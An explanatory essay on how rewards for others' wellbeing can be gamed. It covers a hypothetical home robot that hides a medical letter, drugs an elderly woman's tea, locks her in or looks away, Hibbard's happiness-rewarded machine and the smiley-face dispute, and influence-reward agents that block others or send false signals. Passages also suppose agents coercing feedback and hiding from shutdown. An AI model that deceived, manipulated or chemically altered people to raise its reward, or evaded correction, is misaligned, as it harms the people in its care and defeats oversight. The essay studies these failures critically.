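# Gaming rewards for others' wellbeing: manipulation, paternalism and wireheading of others

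## Rewards for another's good and the ways to game them

A prosocial intrinsic reward is a signal that an artificial agent computes internally from the state or behaviour of others and learns to increase. The signal may track how happy another person seems, how much she earns in a game, how strongly she responds to the agent, or how many options she has. Researchers have given such rewards to simulated agents and a few social robots, hoping that agents rewarded when others do well will help them. Nobody can measure another's good directly, so the reward uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. An agent can often raise the proxy by deceiving a person, making decisions for her or acting on her brain, none of which necessarily benefits her. Machine learning researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

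Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total of future rewards as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The designer writes down the reward and leaves the method to the agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists this freedom among the advantages of the approach, and it is also what makes gaming possible.

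In the simplest case, the reward comes from outside the agent, for example from a game score or a trainer pressing a button. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that the agent computes itself, using only what it observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of its environment. This restriction is severe for a prosocial reward, because another person's feelings are a hidden property.

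Prosocial rewards come in four families. Rewards for others' feelings rise when another is happy or less distressed. Rewards for others' payoffs give the agent a stake in what the group earns. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes one kind, proportional to the group's average, that helped learning agents reach a better outcome in Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating. Influence rewards, which Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reward an agent for how much its action changes what other agents do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that they do this whether or not the change benefits anyone. Rewards for others' options use empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an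 agent's actions determine its future states, which the machine computes for the other person instead of itself.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested such a reward in a small simulation of two agents, each with an energy level that was either high or low. Only one of them, the Possessor, could reach food, which it could eat or pass to its Partner, and the run failed if either went without for too long. The Possessor earned reward by reducing its "drive", the distance between its energy and the level it needed. When the drive counted only its own energy, it rarely shared, even if it could observe the Partner's energy. It began to share when Yoshida and Man set the drive to its own plus half the Partner's. A Possessor with this coupled drive that couldn't observe the Partner's energy fed it constantly, while one that could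 observe it passed food mainly when the Partner ran low.

In that simulation, the Partner's energy entered the reward directly, and passing food was the only way to raise it. Neither is true of a robot and a person. Yoshida and Man suggest that future agents might infer another's inner state from visible emotional behaviour, which is closer to what a robot would have to do but leaves far more room for error.

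### The chain from the world to the reward

A reward of this kind depends on a chain of events. Something happens that changes what a person believes and how she feels. She shows part of this in her face, voice and words. The agent perceives part of what she shows through a camera or microphone, and its software converts that input into a number. The designer cares about her life and how she feels about it, but the learning algorithm responds only to the number.

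Robots with rewards like this already exist. In one experiment in the social robotics survey, Weber and colleagues had the robot Reeti tell jokes and rewarded it for the listener's laughs and smiles. In another, Leite and colleagues gave a chess companion for children a reward equal to the change in the estimated probability that the child was in a good mood. Reeti could choose only among jokes, grimaces and sounds, so it had few ways to earn its reward other than amusing the listener. Opportunities for gaming arise when a robot's actions can affect more of a person's life.

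Suppose a home robot looks after an elderly woman who lives alone. Once an hour, its software classifies her expression. The robot earns 1 if she is smiling, loses 1 if she is weeping, and gets 0 if she is doing neither or if no face is in view. It brings in the post, makes the tea, works the lock on the front door and steers its own camera. On an ordinary day she smiles in three of her fourteen waking hours. The designer expects the robot to increase her smiling by being useful, but it could also do the following.

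The robot could decide for her by keeping the front door locked, because she comes home tired from the market and often in tears from the cemetery. This is control, which acts on the first part of the chain by determining what her world contains. She may well smile more indoors, but she has lost the visits she would have chosen, and the reward does not measure that loss.

The robot could alter what she believes. Suppose the hospital writes to say that a scan has found a tumour and she should come in for treatment, and the robot puts the letter in a drawer. The deception keeps her from learning about the tumour but does nothing to treat it. Her smiles that afternoon are sincere, and even a perfect measure of her feelings would show that she is content.

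It could use stimulation, altering the feeling itself by putting a drug in her tea that makes her euphoric. She smiles all day, though her circumstances haven't changed and she may have read every letter.

The robot could also alter what it perceives. If it turns its camera to the wall when she weeps, it gets a reward of 0 instead of −1, even though nothing about her has changed. People do something similar when they look away from someone in distress.

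Engineers call a behaviour that scores well on a reward while defeating its purpose a degenerate solution. Rough arithmetic with invented figures shows how attractive these can be. A reward of x a day that continues indefinitely adds up to x/(1 − γ), or 100x if γ is 0.99 per day. Three smiles a day are then worth 300 to the robot, and fourteen drugged smiles a day are worth 1,400. If the drug killed her after a year, the total would still be about 1,360. The choice about the letter is less clear-cut. With γ at 0.99, a smile 180 days away counts for about a sixth of a smile today, so a robot that could foresee the benefits of treatment might hand the letter over. With γ at 0.9, the same smile counts for a few billionths, and the robot would leave the letter in the drawer. If the letter instead brought news that her sister had died, which no treatment follows, the robot would leave it there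 at either setting, provided she never found out.

Better sensors would prevent some of these tricks. Cameras on every wall would stop the agent from gaining by looking away, and an instrument that measured her feelings instead of her face would stop it from gaining by coaxing polite smiles out of her. Neither would prevent the tricks with the hidden letter and the tea, because in those cases she does feel well and the instrument would correctly record that. A different proxy may be gamed too, since a theorem implies that hardly any proxy resists gaming by an agent with a wide enough range of behaviour.

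### Wireheading, of oneself and of others

The idea of producing a good feeling directly, without its usual causes, owes a great deal to an accident with a rat. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, the psychologist James Olds describes a rat with a wire in its brain, in or near the hypothalamus, wandering about an enclosure some three feet square. Each time it entered a certain corner, Olds pressed a button to give it about half a second of current. It left, circled and came back. After the third stimulation it stayed, and before long Olds could lead it to whichever corner an observer picked. The wire's exact location is uncertain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, x-rays suggested that the tip lay in or near a different region, the septal area, but nobody verified this definitively. Olds and his instructor Peter Milner then built a box with a lever that let rats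 switch on the current themselves, and they reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

Later experiments measured its strength. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a rat that pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks to reach the current than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to reach a meal. In another experiment, which Olds recounts in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, rats that had 45 minutes a day to eat gave up food almost entirely once they could have the current instead, and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. The effect depended on where the wire was placed. One rat with a wire in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times whether it had the lever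 for one hour a day or all twenty-four.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven drew on these rats for his stories about people addicted to electric current from a brain implant. He coined the word "wireheading" in one of those stories, "Death by Ecstasy", in 1969. Writers on artificial intelligence later used the word for a system that tampers with its own reward signal.

Both of those uses concern an agent that stimulates itself. With his first rat, though, Olds held the button, and the rat went where he wanted it to go. Wireheading another means producing the rewarded state in them directly, by electrode, drug or some other change to the person, instead of improving their life. Niven imagined a device that does this by triggering the pleasure centre of a victim's brain from a distance. Olds recalls a friend's novel in which two lovers with implants offer to exchange push-buttons. He thought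 this "a good joke, but it's not a danger", because wires left in the brain cause scars that can set off epilepsy. That reason does not apply to drugs, which need no wires.

The difference between the two matters because a defence against one may not work against the other. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why organisms and machines might not fake their own rewards, separates agents that maximise a raw input from agents that maximise a goal defined over their beliefs about the world. A light-seeking robot of the first kind may end up pressed against a bulb for ever. An agent of the second kind judges a plan by its present beliefs and goals before acting, so it should reject a plan to corrupt them. If the home robot is of the second kind and its goal is that the woman be happy, it should reject a plan to turn its camera away, because it foresees her weeping out of view. But it would accept a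 plan to drug her tea, because it foresees her being happy. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and adds that specifying the content of an agent's goals stays hard even if the agent never wireheads itself. The plan to drug the tea is an example of this difficulty.

It is also unclear what the rats felt. Olds thought his first animal had "an excited and happy look", and researchers at first assumed the stimulation caused pleasure because animals worked for it. *Seeking motivation and reward* reviews later evidence suggesting that it triggers seeking instead, since it also makes animals move about and sniff more, and work harder for other rewards. A rat may therefore press a lever thousands of times without enjoying it much. An agent could likewise mistake a person's eagerness for happiness, and would then have a reason to make her crave things.

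### Manipulation, paternalism and wireheading

The robot's policies wrong the woman in different ways. Manipulation changes what she believes, wants or does by means that bypass or exploit her judgement, and deception is manipulation through false beliefs. She still chooses, but for reasons that someone has arranged. Paternalism overrides her choice for what someone else believes is her own good. It can leave her judgement intact, since she may know that the door is locked, know why, and object. Wireheading can leave both her beliefs and her choices alone, but how she feels no longer depends on how her life is going.

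One act can fall under two of these. A doctor who falsely tells a patient that he has no fatal disease, to spare him depression, both deceives him and acts paternalistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* observes that such a lie is meant to affect the patient's mood, not any particular choice he makes. In this respect it resembles what the robot does with the letter. The entry also notes that philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, including whether it must be intentional or hidden. This matters for machines because a robot that learned from smile counts to put letters in drawers may have no intention in the ordinary sense, though the woman is just as ignorant of her tumour as if it had.

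Consent matters more in judging brain stimulation than in judging anything else. Olds reports that patients whom doctors had fitted with electrodes, some for intractable pain, stimulated themselves and did better than on drugs. A patient who seeks help for pain is asking for a change in how she feels, which stimulation can provide.

Of the three, only paternalism has many defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person acts paternalistically towards another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. Some philosophers, especially Kantians, hold that this is never permissible with a competent adult. Others allow it within limits. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge and cannot be warned. A "soft" paternalist may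 hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger, but must let him go if he does. A "hard" paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Another defence is that interference can protect a person's own later freedom, as when a state forbids slavery contracts. A third is that people would agree to some interference in advance. Someone who knows she is prone to depression might accept a short intervention to prevent her suicide, and drivers who know they undervalue their future safety might accept a seat-belt law.

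All of these defences make the case for interfering depend on the person's good and on what she knows or would accept. Suppose the front steps are icy and the woman has not noticed. Keeping the door shut until someone has told her is soft paternalism, and few people would object to it. The robot rewarded for her smiles might also keep the door shut that morning. But it would keep the door shut when the steps were dry too, even after she had heard its reasons, as long as she smiled more indoors.

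## Hibbard's machine rewarded for human happiness

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed something like the home robot for the whole of humanity. In a short magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he predicted that within about a hundred years people would build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and that one or a few of them would be in close contact with everyone. He wanted to make sure these machines would be kind.

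He did not think rules could achieve this. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots bound by laws against harming people, but laws are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to guide what the machines learned by giving them an emotion, love, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and to prosper.

To build Hibbard's machine, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into a more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and those predictions could serve as rewards too.

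Hibbard foresaw some of the problems with such a reward. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain if unhappy people died, so he took a mother as his model, because she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also thought a machine that sought people's company might force it on them, and suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it, so that it would have to attract them. He did not discuss that a machine can also attract people by making them dependent on it.

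### The smiley-face dispute

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure. A neural network that learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling people might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. A superintelligence rewarded by that network could get far more reward by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces than by pleasing the few billion people in it.

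In a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which a smiley face would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a human face.

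Yudkowsky replied on the same list (2006) that a machine can tell two things apart without classifying them the way somebody wants. Any computer can distinguish a smiley face from a photograph of a smiling woman, because the pixels differ. Whether it counts both as smiles depends on where it draws the boundary of the class, which neither picture determines.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* illustrates how many possible concepts remain consistent with a set of examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that count and those that don't, and there are 2ᴺ ways to do this. Each new labelled photograph rules out half of the remaining concepts, so 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ are left after n photographs. Even after a million photographs, that number is unimaginably large. The learning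 algorithm has to choose among these concepts using built-in preferences, called its inductive bias, which may not match ours.

He illustrates this with a story that he could never trace to a source. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it made no mistakes on photographs held back for testing, but it failed the Pentagon's tests. Because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, the network had learned to recognise the weather.

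Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know the difference between a smiley face and a person. But his charge of contradiction doesn't hold for his own design. In the 2001 version, simple machines first learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then fix the result in place. The more intelligent machine they build around it could understand that a smiley face is not a happy person and still be rewarded for making smiley faces.

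Yudkowsky's counting argument shows that examples alone do not determine a concept, but it doesn't show that a learner will pick a bad one. Neural networks have since learned many human concepts well from examples. In a later exchange on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued on these grounds that a network might learn a reasonable stand-in for what people want. Another replied that a network trained on people's labels does best by predicting the labels, mistakes included. It would therefore learn what looks happy to the labellers, and a machine rewarded on that basis would get very good at making things look happy. This objection seems to me harder to answer than the one about smiley faces, because it doesn't require the network to make an odd mistake.

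### From smiles to life satisfaction

Hibbard had already changed his design by the time of the quarrel. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a 2004 symposium paper, he replaced the fixed recogniser with two parallel learning processes. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is reinforced when those people are happy. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he now repudiated hard-wired recognition. Yudkowsky thought the change made no important difference, because the machine could mass-produce whatever it counted as agreement, such as tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

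*Magical Categories* contains a second objection, unrelated to classification. Even if the machine's idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers while it was weak, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay added that a machine that foresaw this would have a reason to behave well early on, because keeping the programmers' trust would matter much more than the few smiles it could earn then.

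One could answer that smiles are simply the wrong thing to reward, and Hibbard's next version rewarded something better. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, proposed that any mind with much more than normal human intelligence must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He chose people's own expressions of satisfaction over a formula for well-being because he thought this respected their freedom most. He also added several safeguards:

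- The machine gives great weight to the distant future, so that it does not pander to short-term pleasure.
- Unhappiness counts for more than happiness, which directs help to those who need it and stops a majority from profiting by oppressing a minority.
- A dead person counts as maximally unhappy, so the machine never gains by letting a miserable person die.
- The machine keeps relearning how to recognise people and their emotions, and the general human consensus corrects it.

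These are sensible answers to the failures Hibbard had in mind. A drug that brings a year of euphoria and then death would score very badly under them. But they do not stop the machine from changing people to be satisfied with less, and one of them strengthens its incentive to do so.

On an invented scale, satisfaction runs from −10 to 10 and unhappiness counts double. The woman with the home robot is grieving and scores −5, which counts as −10. Good company and better medicine might raise her to −2, which counts as −4, a gain of 6. Altering her brain so that she is content with whatever happens would raise her to 10, a gain of 20. Doing the same to a cheerful neighbour at 6 would gain only 4. A machine with Hibbard's safeguards would therefore start with the people who suffer most. The human consensus would also do little to stop it, because the people it had altered would agree that they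 were satisfied.

### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard conceded in a September 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, that a machine with the reward he had proposed would modify humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He called the smiley-face argument moot because he had now admitted what he considered the true error.

This objection is stronger than the one about smiley faces because it holds even if the machine recognises happy people perfectly. If a machine mistakes a drawing for a happy person, engineers can hope to fix it with more examples or a better learning algorithm. But the machine in Hibbard's note finds real people, measures their satisfaction correctly, and raises it.

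Let S(c, p) be the satisfaction of a person p in circumstances c, and let p₀ be the person as she is now. Hibbard wanted the machine to search for the circumstances that maximize S(c, p₀). But his reward depends only on the value of S, so the machine can search over both c and p. The best result of this wider search is never lower than that of the narrower one, and it can be much higher. For example, nobody can bring back the woman's dead husband, but a machine that understood her brain might be able to stop her from missing him.

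People sometimes ask to be changed, as patients in pain do, and Hibbard had hoped for much larger changes. His 2001 column imagined human minds moving into machines with a built-in love of everyone, where constant reinforcement would make them unlearn their selfish emotions. He expected people to accept this in return for long life and greater intelligence. Those people would have chosen the change knowing what it involved. But a reward for satisfaction doesn't take that choice into account, so the machine has no reason to ask first unless asking raises satisfaction.

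Hibbard credited two earlier works with describing the general problem. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), a book on a mathematically idealised reinforcement learner, Marcus Hutter warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent which depends on people for its rewards might get more by manipulating or threatening them. Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that a reinforcement learner pursues its reward rather than the goal its designers had in mind when they chose the reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey for the related danger that such an agent may wirehead itself, and then considers agents with goals about the world instead.

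Hibbard's 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proposes a replacement that takes that second route. The machine first learns a model of the world, including the people in it, and only then acts on what the model implies about their values. It judges a predicted future by people's current values, so it gains nothing by changing those values later. A home robot of this kind would consider a future in which the woman was euphoric on drugged tea, find that the woman as she is today would hate it, and not drug her tea.

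This removes the particular incentive Hibbard had found, but it leaves the machine with the hard job of working out what people value. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard called doubts about machines learning human values "overly pessimistic". People also change their minds for good reasons, so a machine that served their 2012 values for ever would serve them badly. If the machine instead updates its model of their values, it must somehow be kept from steering the changes.

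Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that his paper won an AI safety prize but people then largely forgot it. He felt vindicated when the computer scientist Stuart Russell published very similar ideas in his book *Human Compatible*.

### "Make us smile" and "make us happy"

The best-known examples of both failures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines giving a superintelligence the goal "make us smile", which it achieves by paralysing people's facial muscles into constant smiles. If its designers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation: satisfying a stated goal in a way that violates the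 intentions of the people who stated it.

The electrodes in Bostrom's example are a case of wireheading others, and the example makes the same point as Hibbard's note. Bostrom also answers the objection that such a clever machine would know what its designers meant. He says it may well know, but its goal is to make people happy, and the designers' intentions matter to it only as a means to that goal. Hibbard's 2006 accusation of contradiction fails for the same reason.

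Both arguments assume that an agent rewarded for smiles ends up wanting smiles. A contributor to LessWrong later disputed this, arguing that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent that earned reward by telling jokes to people might learn to tell jokes when someone is nearby, along with many other habits, without developing an overriding desire for smiling faces. On this view, saying that the agent would paralyse someone's face is a substantial claim about what training does to its internals, and needs evidence.

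In reply, some expected the habits of a more intelligent system to merge into a few large goals, though these might be strange and hard to describe simply. Another contributor, who had often repeated such scenarios, said he had never meant them as forecasts. He meant that nobody knew how to rule them out, so something equally bad and harder to predict might happen.

The dispute limits what the examples can prove. They show which behaviour would score highest on a reward, and an agent that searches well for high scores may find it, but not every agent trained on the reward will necessarily search that way. Nobody has built Hibbard's machine, and the case against it so far rests on argument.

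### The same reward in 2025

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human text. They criticise the usual practice of having experts judge an AI system's answer before anybody has acted on it, because a system trained this way cannot discover ideas that the experts don't appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens when someone acts on the answer. An assistant that plans someone's exercise could be rewarded based on her heart rate, sleep duration and step count. Rewards could also use what people report, such as how tired they are, whether they liked a cake or how much their head hurts.

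In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network would choose and combine these signals according to the user's goal, so the system would not maximise any one of them for ever. The user's feedback, such as how satisfied she is, would adjust the network over time. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the goal at the top and the grounded signals below it. The top level is close to what Hibbard proposed, applied to one user at a time.

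They present the arrangement as partly a safety measure. An agent that learns continually could notice when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change course. Its reward could be corrected by trial and error, as people revise the targets they set for each other when they see someone gaming them. In the standard thought experiment of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, human concern would lead to a new reward long before the resources ran out. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

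Steven Byrnes (2025), who works full-time on making reinforcement learners safe, replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could fasten the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug her, and one rewarded for her heart rate and activity could threaten to kill her unless she exercised. If the reward includes her feedback, the agent can force her to give good feedback. If it includes signals of happiness and distress, the agent can raise its reward by "forcing or modifying the humans". This is Hibbard's error of 2012. Byrnes says researchers had understood such flaws by 2011, and he cites Dewey's paper, one of the two that Hibbard had credited.

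Byrnes takes the two levels to mean that the user's judgment selects one reward from a large set of possible rewards, though he is not certain that Silver and Sutton intend this. If every reward in the set would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. If feedback is itself the overall goal, as a footnote in the essay allows, the agent can pursue the feedback directly.

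Silver and Sutton have a reasonable case for near-future systems. An exercise app cannot force anyone to do anything, and if it starts recommending foolish things, users will complain and engineers will change it. Byrnes accepts this, calls it the usual debugging loop, and expects it to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable products. He thinks the loop will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and to hide what it is doing until nobody can switch it off.

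The loop can also fail with a much weaker agent. It depends on people showing distress when something has gone wrong. When the home robot hides a letter or drugs someone's tea, the person shows no distress, so trial and error doesn't correct the robot's reward.

Some of Byrnes's readers thought he had picked the wrong problem. One commented that an agent that pursued positive feedback would do so because of what training had taught it to value, and that it would more likely learn some complicated goal that went wrong in alien ways. Byrnes distinguishes an agent's reward from the values it learns from that reward. He points out that people often refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though taking it would be very rewarding, because they do not want to become addicts. An agent might likewise refuse to drug its user even if doing so would raise its reward. But he sees no reason to expect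 an agent's learned values to make up for a bad reward so conveniently.

Byrnes returned to the subject two months later in *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects these failures to become serious again in future systems that depend more on reinforcement learning, because engineers write reward functions in code, not natural language. He thinks a good reward function probably exists, since most people care about others for their own sake and so seem to have one in their brains, but nobody yet knows how it works.

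## Agents rewarded for influencing other agents

Agents with an influence reward already exist, unlike Hibbard's machine, though only in simulation. Jaques and colleagues designed the reward to get agents to cooperate. Earlier social rewards either suited a single game or required each agent to see the others' rewards. Agents can more easily see each other's actions, so Jaques and colleagues rewarded them for changing what other agents do. They expected agents to coordinate better if their actions depended on one another.

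### Measuring influence

Suppose agent A acts, and agent B sees what A did and then acts. A's reward depends on how B's choice would have changed if A had acted differently. The software calculates B's probabilities for its next action under each action A could have taken, then averages them, giving more weight to the actions A was more likely to take. This average describes how B would behave if it took no notice of A. The further B's probabilities given A's actual action are from this average, the larger A's reward.

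If A took action a, its influence on B is

c = Σ P(b|a) log₂ [P(b|a) / P(b)]

where the sum runs over B's possible actions b, and P(b) is the averaged probability. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and with logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits. An agent with several neighbours adds up its influence on each. Its total reward at each step is αe + βc, where e is what it earns in the game and the designer chooses the weights α and β.

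The average of c over A's actions is the mutual information between A's action and B's, which is how much an observer learns about one action from knowing the other. Mutual information is the sum of P(a,b) log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] over all pairs of actions. Since P(a,b) = P(a)P(b|a), the P(a) inside the logarithm cancels, leaving the sum of P(a) times c over all a. Empowerment also uses mutual information, but between an agent's actions and its future states.

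### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games, each with five agents who earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so greedy picking strips the orchard. An agent can also fine another agent 50 points, but loses one point itself each time. Everyone does better when more agents cooperate, but each agent has an incentive to leave that to the others.

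The experiments compared three versions of the reward. In the simplest, some agents were influencers and the software read the others' probabilities directly from their neural networks. In another, agents influenced each other by sending messages. In the last, each agent learned to predict what the others would do and used its predictions to estimate its own influence, so it needed no access to their networks. Jaques and colleagues ran each setting with five random seeds and reported the best settings they found. The group's total scores at the end of training were:

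| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat agents with no social reward in both games. None beat the earlier method in both, though that method let agents see each other's rewards. Agents that could see each other's actions but were not rewarded for influence did somewhat better than the baseline and worse than those that were rewarded for it, so the reward itself made a difference.

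Some details complicate this result. In Cleanup, the best setting for influence through actions also rewarded agents for being influenced. In Harvest, the group sometimes scored very highly because one agent never learned to pick apples, leaving more for the others. Jaques and colleagues dropped those runs, as earlier work had done, and showed that the influence agents still led on scores weighted by equality. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest group scores, so the main results would have left out settings in which influence hurt the group.

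In Cleanup, the reward led one agent to help others in a way nobody had programmed. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples, but this agent, coloured purple in the video and the only one trained to influence, moved only to go after an apple. When it set off, a yellow agent that could not see the apple learned that one must be there and changed its plans. When it stood still, an agent cleaning the river learned that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance bees use to tell each other about food.

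They also built a small test in which one agent was shut in a box, and the other could open the box or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. The free agent never opened the box when trained without the influence reward, but did so in 88% of runs when trained with it, and its influence reward jumped at that moment. But opening the box was the only way it could greatly affect the other agent, and that happened to be helpful. An agent that could shut a free agent in a box might have earned influence reward that way too.

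Rewarding agents directly for what others earn has a different weakness. In the same study, agents rewarded for their own apples plus a share of everyone else's collected more in total. But in Cleanup, whenever a group of them scored more than 20 points, at least one agent scored zero or below. The reward depended on the total, regardless of how it was divided.

### One bit for a signal, one bit for a blocked corridor

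Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that it "may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weights.

In the first, the orchard has apples half the time. A walks towards it when there are apples and stands still when there are none. B cannot see the orchard, so it copies A. Given A's action, B's action has probability 1, but averaged over A's possible actions, its probability is ½. A therefore earns 1 × log₂(1/½), which is one bit.

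In the second, B wants to go down a corridor to reach some apples. Half the time A stands in the way and B turns back, and half the time A steps aside and B goes through. B's action again has probability 1 given what A did, and probability ½ averaged over A's actions. A earns one bit, as before, although B now fails to reach the apples half the time.

A can even earn more reward through force than through honest advice. If B followed A's signal only three times in four, perhaps because it sometimes had a better option, A would earn about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what it gets for blocking the corridor. B is free to ignore advice, and each time it does, A's measured influence falls.

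The formula gives A no reward for blocking the corridor all the time, because B would then always turn back and its actual and averaged probabilities would be the same. A has to let B through sometimes to earn any reward, and in this example it earns the most by blocking the corridor at random half the time.

Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues had already used a similar quantity to design a deliberately hostile video game opponent. It was meant to increase its own empowerment, reduce the player's, and affect the player's next state as much as possible. According to Jaques and colleagues, agents with the last of these goals tended to stay near the player. The prediction-based influence agents also had an incentive to stay near other agents, because they were rewarded only for influence over agents they could see.

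### Messages that a listener can ignore

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the problem because nobody has to act on a message. In their second experiment, each agent sent one symbol at every step, which the others received at the next step. There were nine possible symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The part of each agent that chose messages earned the influence reward, while the part that controlled its movement learned only from the game's rewards. A listener should therefore change its plans only if doing so helps it earn more, which means a speaker can gain influence only by saying something useful.

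Their results fit this argument. Listeners mostly ignored the messages, since an agent's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 runs with different settings and seeds, agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because settings that help agents learn well could raise both influence and earnings without one causing the other.

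The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Suppose B cannot see the orchard, which has apples one day in five. A trip that finds apples gains 3 points and a wasted trip loses 1. Without a message, B stays home, because going every day would lose an average of 0.2 points a day. If A calls only when there are apples, B goes whenever A calls and gains an average of 0.6 points a day. A earns an influence reward of about 0.72 bits.

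Now suppose A also calls on three of every eight days without apples. It then calls on half of all days, and only two calls in five are true. But B still gains 0.6 points on average by answering a call, so it keeps answering. B's gain falls to 0.3 points a day, half what it was, while A's reward rises to one bit.

B is better off listening to A's calls than ignoring them, even if it knows exactly how often they are true. B's freedom to ignore A guarantees only that listening does B some good, and A's false calls can take away much of that benefit. Jaques and colleagues expect a speaker that sends unreliable messages to lose influence when agents meet repeatedly, though they acknowledge that this may not happen when agents meet only once. In this example, A meets B every day and gains influence despite being unreliable.

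A listener that learns slowly can end up worse off than if it had never listened. Suppose B judges A by its last hundred calls and keeps answering as long as more than a quarter were true, which is where B breaks even. After a hundred honest calls, A could start tossing a coin to decide whether to call, without looking at the orchard, and earn a full bit a day. Only a fifth of these calls would be true, so B would lose an average of 0.2 points on each one it answered, and it would answer more than ninety before it stopped. In the experiments, listeners learned alongside the same speakers throughout training, which gave them a good chance to adapt.

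### What later work found

Researchers have documented little gaming of the influence reward itself. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, reviewed methods that let agents shape one another's learning and called the possibilities for deception largely unexplored. He credits Jaques and colleagues with a general warning about deception, but their caveats are narrower. His strongest evidence of harm comes from a deliberate attack in which Lin and colleagues cut a trained team's win rate in the video game StarCraft II from 98.9% to zero by manipulating what one member observed.

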